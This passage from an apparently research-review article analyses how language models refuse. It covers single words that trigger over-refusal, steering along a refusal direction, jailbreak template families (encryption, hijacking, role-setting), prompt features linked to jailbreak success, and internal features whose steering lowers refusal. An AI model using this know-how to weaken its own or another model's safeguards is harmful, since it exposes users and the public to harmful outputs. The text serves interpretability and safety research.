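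The size of the movement also predicted the change in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65. When a word moved the activation unusually far in a particular prompt, refusal also tended to rise unusually much. The researchers removed the average effect of each prompt and each word before computing the correlation, so it doesn't come from some words being stronger in general or some prompts being closer to refusal.

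Activations at the harm word's own position were much less informative, with a correlation of about 0.2. Between 70% and 88% of the difference there was specific to the word. A classifier reading the attention layers' value vectors at that position still separated unseen harm words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy, so information about harm was already present. A probe placed there would detect harm words very well but give little indication of which ones would cause a refusal.

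### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test whether the shift causes refusals, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a multiple a of the shared part from the activations of prompts with a harm word. They added the same amount to prompts with the neutral partner. The difference between the two became

$$(h^{\text{harm}}-a\mu)-(h^{\text{neutral}}+a\mu)=D-2a\mu$$

At a = 0.5, this removes exactly one μ, so the shared part disappears and the other parts remain. On new combinations in Qwen3.5 4B, subtracting this amount lowered refusal by 8.0 points, and adding it raised refusal by 8.6 points.

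The researchers then tested larger shifts in all eight models. On harmful prompts with an inserted harm word, subtracting 1.5 times a model's average shift undid 41% of the word's effect in Llama and 92% in Phi-4-mini and the smallest Qwen model. Adding the same amount to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points without changing the text. Random vectors of equal length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

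Those random vectors are a weak control because they disturb the model less overall. For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues enlarged one random vector per model until it changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the shared direction did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose. The shared direction still removed more refusals in every model, but its lead was smaller in the two largest. It cut refusals by 22 points in Qwen3.5 9B, compared with about 11 for the random vector, and by 25 points in Qwen3.5 27B, compared with about 14. General disturbance could therefore account for roughly half of the effect in these two models.

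Even if the direction clearly outperformed random vectors, that would not show it was unique, since Joad and colleagues found 11 interchangeable refusal directions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe's refusal direction and the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature produced different internal patterns but indistinguishable behaviour.

The dose test most relevant to over-refusal used 1,319 safe prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful. Qwen3.5 4B refused 88.6% of them. Subtracting half of the average shift lowered this rate by 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting three times the average shift lowered it by 21.5 points, to about two thirds of the prompts, without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. The direction is therefore one cause of over-refusal in this model, but most of the refusals remain even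 after a large amount of it is removed at one layer.

### Scoring 71,583 words

Zhang and colleagues next used the direction to score 71,583 English words. They added each word to the end of 48 safe prompts that Qwen3.5 4B refused, then averaged how far the word moved the activation along the direction. This took about 3.4 million readings, none of which required the model to write a reply. Measuring the same combinations by behaviour, with ten replies each, would take about 34 million replies.

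Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. Words for weapons scored somewhat lower, with "bomb" at the 97th percentile and "shoot" at the 91st.

The scores depended heavily on the prompts used for the scan. When the researchers repeated the scan with 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refused, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile and "shoot" to the 25th. The rank correlation between the two scans was only 0.32. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" also scored high in the second scan, though they had no effect on refusal.

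Zhang and colleagues could not tell from activations alone which list was better, so they compared both with actual refusals. On new prompts, the first list's ranking of 40 test words had a correlation of 0.92 with the words' effect on refusal, compared with 0.55 for the second list.

When the researchers added the ten highest-scoring words from the second list to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost always answered, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. However, in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. If a request for a birthday message ends with a slur, for example, the model may be declining to write an offensive message rather than overreacting to a stray word.

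The scan also did better than the researchers' intuition. They had chosen 24 words, in six groups, that they expected to lower refusal, including words suggesting an educational or professional purpose. None of the groups worked, and one raised refusal by 7.5 points. Ten words from the low end of the second list lowered refusal of safe prompts by an average of 30 points. Someone working only from replies could have found such words only by testing many candidates that seemed unrelated to safety.

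The word rankings differed between models, and the other seven had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the ranking for Qwen3.5 4B. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the researchers scanned only eight prompts for each of those seven models. Still, 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models, so different model families share part of the sensitivity.

### Testing the scores on replies

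Zhang and colleagues tested the lists in all eight models in two ways. First, they added 40 words from across the range of scores to new prompts that each model refused about half the time, and checked whether higher-scoring words caused more refusals.

In the second test, they edited safe OR-Bench prompts that most of the models refused. They replaced the highest-scoring word in each prompt with the lowest-scoring of the synonyms a language model suggested. As a control, they replaced a word whose score was near zero.

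| Model | Added words: correlation of score with refusal change | Safe prompts refused before replacement (%) | Fall after replacing the top word (points) | Fall after replacing the control word (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.96 | 33.1 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.82 | 62.9 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.92 | 92.9 | 27.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.83 | 93.7 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.78 | 89.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
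| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.78 | 87.9 | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.91 | 48.1 | 20.4 | 3.3 |

Replacing one word removed 25% to 44% of refusals, depending on the model. Llama's refusal rate fell only a little, mostly because it was low to begin with. More than half of the refusals remained in every model, so a single word is a common cause of over-refusal but does not explain most cases.

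The list was more useful for finding the word to replace than for choosing its replacement. A random harmless synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the lowest-scoring synonym lowered it by only 2 to 8 more. The difference in score between the old and new words hardly predicted how much a replacement lowered refusal. The shift that the replacement caused in the prompt's activation predicted this better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80.

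Some replacements also changed the request. Two language models that had not written the synonyms rated only 33% and 53% of the edited prompts as making the same request as the originals, compared with more than 80% for the control replacements in both cases. Among the prompts that both models rated as making the same request, replacing the top word still lowered refusal by 5 to 20 points, so changes in meaning cannot explain the whole effect. The same sensitivity to wording can also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

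### From the word to the answer

In Qwen3.5 4B, Zhang and colleagues also traced which layers produce the shift. Some layers, including attention layers, move information between token positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Nearly all of the shift arose from layer 18 of 32 onward, and MLP layers wrote 73% of it. Direct attention to the harm word contributed 1%, and the harm word received no more attention than its neutral partner.

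The model may use information from the word's position more than the 1% figure suggests. An MLP layer has no access to other positions, so that information must reach the end of the prompt before the MLP layers can turn it into a refusal signal. It may travel through the tokens in between. It may also travel through Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, as standard attention layers do. Qwen's model page lists three of them for every standard attention layer. The Gated DeltaNet layers directly wrote 24% of the shift, and the 1% does not include them.

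In an earlier study, *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues attributed over-refusal to excessive attention to words such as "kill". They asked Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B to classify questions as safe or unsafe, then weighted the attention to each word by its influence on the answer. Alarming words had about as much influence in safe questions as in unsafe ones. This suggests that the models failed to discount the words in a safe context, but it doesn't show that alarming words receive more attention than neutral ones. Zhang and colleagues compared alarming words with neutral ones, for refusal itself rather than safety classification, and found no difference in Qwen3.5 4B. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons.

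Other evidence supports a major role for late MLP layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts in 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its chat version. Early attention layers made the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart, while late MLP layers increased the evidence for refusal. On XSTest, safe prompts that the models refused scored higher on both measures than safe prompts they answered.

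Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found a different balance between attention and MLP layers in four models, including Phi-4-mini. Attention layers supplied most of the signal that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and the contributions of MLP layers were more diffuse. But they studied only the layers that feed into a refusal direction taken from an earlier part of the network. In Phi-4-mini, the last layer they identified was layer 13. Zhang and colleagues read activations about seven eighths of the way through each model, so the results may differ because they come from different stages of the network.

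The word study doesn't show when the sensitivity develops, but comparisons with base models suggest that it develops during chat training. Weng and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were already easy to separate in base models, but the MLP layers contributed more to refusal in all 18 chat versions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in OLMo-3, an open model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent before chat training. Kim and Kim's planted keywords show how such training could attach refusal to a particular word.

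Researchers can also work backward from the refusal signal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses gradients to find the features in early layers that most influence a refusal direction. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. Removing words from that prompt might show that "hugging" mattered, but it would not show that the model associated the word with sexual content.

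### How far the two measurements agree

The behavioural and internal measurements agree well enough to predict each other on new words and prompts. Part of this agreement is expected, because Zhang and colleagues read activations late in the network, just before the reply, when little computation remains before the output. The weak correlation at the word's own position shows that an internal reading taken earlier can fail to match behaviour.

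The correlation between how far an inserted word shifted the activation along the direction and how much refusal rose also varied across the eight models, from 0.32 to 0.77. When the researchers held the total size of the shift constant, the correlations were lower, from 0.22 to 0.53. Part of the original correlation therefore reflects how far the activation moved overall, regardless of direction.

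Zhang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of method. To choose words for their first synonym test, they deleted each word in turn and measured how far the activation moved back along the direction. This is leave-one-out attribution with an internal measurement in place of the refusal probability. In seven of the eight models, the precomputed list worked about as well as this search, which has to start again for every prompt.

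The direction responds to a word's context as well as the word itself. XSTest's safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts often share the word "kill", yet the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. Replacing "kill" may prevent a refusal by changing how the model represents the whole request.

All the main refusal figures depend on one label, explicit refusal, which records whether a reply contains a statement that the assistant cannot or will not help. A reply that apologises and then answers counts as a refusal, while one that changes the subject without declining does not. The label does not measure whether the user got useful help or whether the answer did harm. In one of the dose tests on Qwen3.5 4B, the researchers also measured whether replies gave substantive help. Substantive help rose by 7.2 points when they subtracted the direction and fell by 8.2 when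 they added it, so in that test the intervention changed the content of the replies as well as their wording.

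## Whether successful jailbreaks share a cause

The synonym tests showed that a single word causes some over-refusals. Jailbreaks are longer and more varied. Some disguise the wording of a harmful request, some assign the model a role, and some move from a harmless topic to a harmful one. One fix could stop many of the successful ones if they work for the same reason, but otherwise a defence built from known attacks may fail against a new one.

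### Prompt features and a causal graph

In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for shared causes among readable features of the prompt. They combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, for 35,000 attempts. The templates belong to three families. "Encryption" templates disguise sensitive text, "hijacking" templates dictate the model's wording or change its task, and "setting" templates assign identities or rules.

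The researchers labelled each prompt with 37 features. They used simple programs to measure some, such as length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o to assess others, such as whether the prompt has a commanding tone or gives the model an idealised character. They also recorded whether each reply was harmful, contained a warning, refused, offered constructive guidance or was neutral. A reply could have several of these labels.

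A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct cause as an arrow. This one has 42 nodes, one for each prompt feature and each type of reply. Pan and colleagues built a system called Causal Analyst to learn the arrows in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to predict the types of reply from the prompt.
2. They converted the same model's activations into a vector and multiplied it, entry by entry, by the labelled features and predicted reply types.
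3. They used an existing method, DAG-GNN, to find the set of arrows that best reconstructed the resulting vectors.

DAG-GNN stores the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix A. The arrows must not form a loop, because then a variable would be one of its own causes. To rule out loops, the method requires that

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl[(I+\alpha\,A\circ A)^m\bigr]-m=0$$

Here m is the number of nodes, α is a positive constant, A∘A is the matrix A with every entry squared, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The diagonal collects the strength of every route that returns to its starting node. With two nodes and arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, the left side equals 2α²a²b², which is zero only if one of the arrows is missing. Because the expression changes smoothly with A, a computer can adjust all the arrows gradually instead of comparing graphs one by one.

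Pan and colleagues also ruled out many arrows in advance by assuming that features of one attack family could not cause features of another, and that within a family, arrows could run only from broad strategies to specific features. These rules left 628 of the 1,764 entries in the matrix, and the final graph has 213 arrows. Two older algorithms found 174 and 381 arrows under the same rules. The new graph includes all 174 arrows from the smaller of those graphs, and the larger one includes all 213 arrows from the new graph. This agreement is reassuring about the search method, but all three graphs depend on the same data and assumptions.

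From the graph, Pan and colleagues concluded that a few features, chiefly an idealised character and the number of steps in the task, drive jailbreaks across all types of attack and reply. Their summary of direct causes, which lists the top five for each type of reply, is less clear-cut. Harmful answers and warnings have the same top five, and four of these are also in the top five for refusals. The number of steps is missing from the refusal list, and the idealised character is missing from the list for neutral replies. The lists also don't show whether a feature makes each type of reply more or less likely. They identify features that affect how a model responds, which is a weaker result than finding what makes jailbreaks succeed.

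### Whether the graph is causal

Pan and colleagues checked that the graph reflected real patterns by shuffling the replies so that they no longer matched the prompts, then repeating the training. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, and the F1 score for predicting reply types fell from 0.81 to 0.66. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. A score of 0.66 can mean almost no skill, since always predicting a label that applies half the time scores 0.67.

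The check shows that the original graph depends on a real association between prompts and replies. It cannot show that the association is causal, because shuffling removes any correlation, causal or not. For example, a graph with an arrow from umbrella sales to wet streets would also lose that arrow if someone shuffled the street records.

The fall in F1 is even less informative about the arrows, because F1 measures the classifier that predicts replies. That classifier scored 0.80 when Pan and colleagues trained it without learning a graph, so most of the drop to 0.66 must come from the shuffled replies, whatever the quality of the graph.

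The two graphs also differ by exactly 135 changes, the smallest number possible for graphs with 213 and 78 arrows, so every arrow in the shuffled graph must also appear in the original. These 78 arrows may connect prompt features to each other, since shuffling the replies doesn't change those relationships. If so, they could be correct, but they would not be evidence about jailbreaks.

A larger difficulty is that the 35,000 attempts come from only 100 templates. Most of the features belong to the template, so changing the request or the model repeats the same combinations. Suppose ten templates with both an idealised character and many steps succeed 40% of the time, while ten with neither succeed 10% of the time. We could not tell from these results which feature matters, and sending the same templates to more models would not help. A cause outside the 37 features, such as the template writer's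 skill, could also produce both the features and the success.

Stronger evidence would come from changing one feature while holding the rest of the prompt fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did with single words. Pan and colleagues report that strengthening the features they identified raised success rates in four open models, but they controlled only for prompt length, so other features might have worked as well.

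The graph also has no node for the model, so it averages over all seven and cannot show whether a feature works the same way in each. The models are old, too. Four date from 2023, and the newest, GPT-4o, is the only closed one and is listed as released in October 2024. The grading instructions were to judge replies by Chinese laws and values, with particular sensitivity to politics. One reply that counted as harmful only insulted a pop singer, so some of the "jailbreaks" in the data are much milder than instructions for a crime.

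The graph identifies features that predict replies and are worth testing by experiment, but for these reasons "causal" is too strong a word for the result.

### Recovering the request behind the disguise

The same study includes a text-only defence. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Qwen2.5 7B to state the real intent of a disguised prompt, so that an ordinary safety filter could judge that statement instead of the prompt. One example prompt contained an instruction to repeat a political claim, surrounded by distractions. A basic version of the extractor reported only the claim. The full version, called the Guardrail Advisor, also reported that the user wanted the model to reinforce the claim by repeating it.

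The researchers scored both versions' descriptions of the intent by how many words and phrases they shared with reference descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the advisor averaged 21.7 and the basic version 16.2. Both scores are low, although a correct description in different words would also score poorly. The advisor had a clearer effect on attacks. With it in place, strengthened attacks succeeded 5% of the time on the researchers' own prompts and 0.13% on a public benchmark, compared with 28% and 13% for Qwen without it.

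It is uncertain whether the causal graph contributed to this. In the main description, the advisor receives both the prompt and the graph, but the training instructions in the appendix include only the prompt. The basic version had the same training data and no graph, so if the appendix is right, it is unclear why the two versions differ. Pan and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal. An advisor that mistakes unusual but safe prompts for malicious ones would lower attack success rates while making the model less useful.

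### Predicting success from activations

If successful jailbreaks changed a model's activations in the same way, a probe trained on some attacks should detect when other attacks succeed. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. It reports 10,800 attempts, 300 more than the 10,500 possible pairings of method and request, so the total may include the requests in their original form.

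The prompts were tested on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an automatic grader classified each reply as harmful or harmless. The median success rate across jailbreak methods ranged from 2% on Llama 3.2 3B to 26% on Ministral 8B. Four different methods had the highest success rate on at least one model, so the models did not share a single greatest weakness even at the prompt level.

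The researchers then trained probes to predict jailbreak success from the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can detect combinations of features that a single direction would miss. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would score 50%. When the training data included every attack method, accuracy on new prompts was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

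Kirch and colleagues tested whether probes transfer between jailbreak methods by leaving each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, and few probes exceeded 80%. Transfer was consistently better on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no explicit safety training. They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different internal features.

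Another explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the attack methods. Suppose one method succeeds 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. A probe that only identifies the method can predict success with 80% accuracy, without detecting anything about why individual prompts succeed. It would have no basis for predicting success with a third method, even if all three worked in the same way. Comparing successful and failed prompts within each method would help to separate the two explanations. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

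In either case, a detector may look much more reliable when developers test it on new examples of familiar attacks than it will be against an unfamiliar attack.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for a common sign of jailbreak success in how features influence each other. They studied 30 pairs of prompts on Llama 2 7B, each with a harmless request and an attack. For each prompt, they drew a graph of the active features in the first six layers, with edges weighted by how strongly one feature influenced the next. They obtained the features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.

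Their main measure, path rerouting, compares the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph with the same paths under attack. The weight A(p) of a path p is the product of its edge weights, and the rerouting score is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$R(p)=\frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p)-A_{\text{harmless}}(p)|}{A_{\text{harmless}}(p)}$$

For example, a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.20. If the attack reduces the second edge to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05, and the score is 0.75.

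Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with success (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). Its p-value was 0.010, just below the 0.0125 that a standard correction for testing four measures would require. The other three measures had p-values above 0.26, yet the confidence intervals for two of them also exclude zero, contrary to what Wagle and colleagues state. This disagreement between two ways of testing the same correlation suggests that four successes can establish little.

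The result also depended on the researchers' choice of layers and prompts. When they extended the graphs to the first 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. The new scores for the 30 pairs were almost unrelated to the old ones. Wagle and colleagues blame inaccurate transcoders in the added layers, but two of the original six layers had the same problem. In one of them, the transcoder captured only 21% of the variation in the MLP output.

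Path rerouting was exactly zero for all 500 further pairs. The harmless and harmful prompts in those pairs were about unrelated topics, so their graphs shared no paths to compare. The measure therefore applies only when an attack is similar to the harmless prompt it is paired with.

The clearest pattern was among 11 attacks that led from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The four that succeeded had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, and the seven that failed scored 0.67 or less. Wagle and colleagues found this division after seeing the outcomes, so it needs a test on new prompts. If the division holds, it would suggest that successful attacks of this type share a common sign. That is compatible with the poor transfer between attack types that Kirch and colleagues found.

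### Restoring refusal

Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed does not identify which internal changes matter. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looks for these changes in one successful jailbreak at a time. Its method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers when the request is written as a jailbreak. LOCA then searches for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that makes the model refuse again.

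The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first stretches or shortens the plain request's sequence of tokens to match the jailbreak's. It then considers every combination of a token i in the jailbreak and a direction v from a sparse autoencoder. For each combination, it estimates the effect of moving the jailbreak's activation along v to the value it has in the plain request:

$$d(i,v)=\bigl[\nabla_{h_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{plain}}\,\|\,p_{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\bigr]\,\bigl[(h_{\text{plain}}-h_i)\cdot v\bigr]$$

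KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to each prompt. The first bracket is the rate at which the divergence changes as the activation moves along v, and the second is how far the activation has to move. If the divergence falls by 0.8 per unit and the distance is 1.5 units, the estimated change is −1.2.

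LOCA repeatedly makes the change with the most negative estimate. It recalculates all the estimates after each change because one change can alter the effect of the next. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, choosing all the changes at once gave worse results, and so did averaging the rates over tokens.

Kumar and Ahuja used the jailbreaks that Kirch and colleagues had collected, and they allowed up to 20 changes in a single layer. They counted a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matched the first token of the reply to the plain request.

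| Model | Average number of changes to restore refusal | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 to 8 | early layers |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | layer 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | layer 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | layer 36 onward |

In Llama, the method restored the first token in every case from layer 7 onward. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes.

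The average of six changes is small compared with the tens of thousands of features in a typical sparse autoencoder, but it is not necessarily the minimum. LOCA takes whichever step looks best at each point, and a different combination might need fewer steps. The changes also restore refusal but may not reverse what the jailbreak did, since a strong enough push toward refusal could overcome a jailbreak that worked in some other way.

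A case study shows how hard the explanations can be to interpret. The jailbreak told Llama that it was in a special mode with fewer restrictions, and the request concerned illegal firearms. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that is usually active after harmful requests, and the other weakened one that is active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the jailbreak both hid the harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

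In layer 3, it took five changes to make the model refuse the same jailbreak, and most of the features changed had no obvious connection to harm. One was active on text about website cookies and newsletters. The last change completed the return to refusal even though it strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misread that feature. Even for one prompt, the explanation depends on which layer is examined.

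Kumar and Ahuja also report that the first token is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse when a refusal and a harmful answer begin with the same word, such as "I". This happened in 10% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs. Some jailbreaks also make the model refuse first and then answer, so restoring the opening of a refusal does not prevent the harmful answer. On a sample of 50 Llama jailbreaks, however, an automatic grader that read the full replies confirmed that LOCA stopped more harmful answers than the two earlier methods.

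LOCA worked equally well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two prompts at random, which weakens the claim that it explains jailbreaks token by token. They suspect that most tokens in a plain harmful request carry similar safety information, so any of them could supply the missing signal. If so, the values LOCA copies represent the request as a whole more than the meaning of particular words.

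Kumar and Ahuja do not count how often the same features recur across jailbreaks. Their method could be used to test for a common mechanism, which would be more likely if a few features restored refusal in most cases than if each prompt required a different set.

Wagle and colleagues also tried to restore refusal. For each of their four successful attacks, they set to zero the three new features that had become most active, but the model still complied every time. They took this as a sign that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, so that others compensate when a few are removed.

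The contrast with LOCA suggests that the most active features may simply not be the most influential, a possibility Wagle and colleagues also mention. LOCA chooses features by their estimated effect on the reply and moves them toward their values in a prompt that the model refused, whereas Wagle and colleagues chose the most active features and deleted them. The models and layers also differed, so the failure of four deletions is weak evidence that jailbreaks are too diffuse to reverse with a few changes.

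Kirch and colleagues intervened more broadly, adjusting the activations of every token in a middle layer until a probe would predict refusal. On 100 harmful requests without jailbreaks, this reduced harmful answers, and adjustments based on small neural networks worked better than those based on linear probes. The experiment shows that the probes had found features that affect compliance in general, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks succeed by changing those features.

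### Searching for concepts that lower refusal

In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) searched a model's features for any that would weaken refusal when added to its activations, whereas LOCA starts with a jailbreak. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B, using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for each model.

To measure the effect, they trained a linear probe on the final layer to give every prompt a refusal score r. They then added one feature at a time to 5,000 harmful requests and averaged the change in the score:

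$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\bigl[r^{(i)}(x)-r(x)\bigr]$$

Here N is the number of requests, and r⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the score of request x after adding feature i. A negative result means the feature lowers refusal. Natural activation strengths differed between features by a factor of 60 to 120, so the researchers scaled each addition to a level that the feature reaches in ordinary text. Adding the same amount of every feature would have been far too much for some and barely noticeable for others.

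Most features changed the average refusal score by well under 1%, but a few had much larger effects. The strongest lowered the score by about 30% in Llama and Ministral but by about 2% in Qwen. The researchers kept the lowest 0.1%, or about 66 features per model, for further study.

The features also responded to different kinds of text. Public code was the most common source of the text that most strongly activated 96 of Ministral's top 100 features, while general web text was the most common source for 86 of Qwen's. Llama's features had a wider mixture of web pages, code and academic writing. This supports the view that each model has its own weaknesses, although differences in the autoencoders could explain some of the variation. When Peng and colleagues changed one training setting of an autoencoder at a time, 32 to 38 of the top 50 features still had a match.

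The internal refusal score is only a weak guide to which jailbreak scenarios work. The researchers had a language model turn features into written scenarios and compared three groups of them in existing attacks. Scenarios from features that lowered the score most had an average success rate of 72.6%, compared with 69.4% for features with almost no effect and 68.0% for features that raised the score. The order matches the prediction, but the rates differ by less than five percentage points. Peng and colleagues note that success also depends on how well a scenario suits the request.

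Their scenarios made some attacks on closed models more successful and others less so, which suggests that models share some weaknesses but not all.

### Shared features through different routes

Pan and colleagues found prompt features that have an effect across attacks, while Kirch and colleagues found that activation patterns that predict success in some attacks do not predict it in others. Both findings could hold, despite their apparent conflict, because the two studies measured different stages of the process. The same prompt feature, such as the number of steps, could lead to different activations depending on the rest of the prompt. Those activations could then lower refusal in the same way at the end of the network.

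A small invented example shows how all of this can be true together. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are

$$\ell=2-x-y$$

where x and y are the strengths of two internal features. In one type of attack, y is always 0, and adding steps to the task raises x from 1 to 3. The log-odds fall from +1 to −1, so the model changes from refusing to answering. In another type, x is always 0, and adding steps raises y from 1 to 3 with the same result.

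Someone studying the prompts would correctly find that more steps make both attacks succeed. A probe trained only on the first attack would learn to predict success when x is high. On the second attack, it would always predict refusal, so its accuracy would equal the attack's failure rate. Reversing the first attack would mean lowering x, while reversing the second would mean lowering y. Yet both attacks would reduce the same final quantity, ℓ, and a measurement of ℓ would predict the outcome of either.

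For each of twelve familiar types of scenario, Peng and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations and reduced the refusal score by adding it. Many kinds of framing can therefore lower one internal signal. Arditi and colleagues had shown earlier that a single direction can switch refusal on or off in many models. The steps that precede this change in refusal may still differ between jailbreaks, and a jailbreak can weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

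The papers disagree more directly about whether jailbreaks suppress safety features. Wagle and colleagues found no correlation between suppression and success, and they argue that attacks bypass a model's safety mechanisms instead of turning them off. In LOCA's case study, strengthening a feature for harmful requests was one of the two changes that restored refusal. But Wagle and colleagues' result is not good evidence that safety features stay active during a jailbreak. Their measure of "safety suppression" counts every feature whose activation falls by more than half, even if it is unrelated to safety. They also compared each attack with a harmless prompt, where features for detecting harm are unlikely to be active anyway.

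None of these studies traces a shared prompt feature through to the reply. Doing so would require pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, such as the number of steps, across several types of attack and several models. Researchers could first check whether the feature changes the refusal rate for each type of attack, then swap activations within each pair to find which internal features carry the effect. If the same internal features carried it for every type, the attacks would share a cause inside the model as well as in the prompt. If they differed, a developer would need several internal defences against attacks with similar prompts.

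## One visible failure, several internal causes

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The reply can be identical in both cases, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting refusals. They can do so by reading the model's activations, but only if they look in the right place.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

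Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. They chose these positions after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the template's closing tokens were missing. The request is complete at both positions, so the drop in refusals suggested that refusal often forms between them.

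At each position, they located two groups of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which group the model's errors resembled:

| Error | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request answered | closer to harmful requests | closer to answered requests |
| Harmless request refused | closer to harmless requests | closer to refused requests |

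Activations at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second grouped by whether the model refused. This applies to both kinds of refusal failure. In an over-refusal, the model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, both taken at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions have different meanings.

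To separate them, Zhao and colleagues reversed the usual link between harm and negative words. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now called for an agreeable word:

| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
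| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary use but "Certainly" in this test, so it must do more than favour negative words. The refusal direction, by contrast, does seem to favour negative words. It changes "Certainly" to "No" for harmful requests, although a stronger representation of harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

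The other result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because the model would have answered "No" to a harmless request anyway. A reader of the blog version, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, also pointed out that "No" is an answer here, whereas a refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that express refusal. The direction may therefore be more closely related to the wording of a reply than to a decision to decline.

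Readings taken at the end of an instruction can depend on which token is there. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token explained the harmfulness readings in 71 of 75 training runs. If one set of requests ends in question marks more often than another, that alone could make their readings differ. This problem affects the "Certainly" test less, because the request stays the same while the direction changes.

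Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low for jailbreaks, but the harm signal stayed high for some. They used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation falls in the harmful or harmless group. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. In many of these cases, Qwen2 had answered a request even though its activation fell in the harmful group.

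### Which signal each attack lowers

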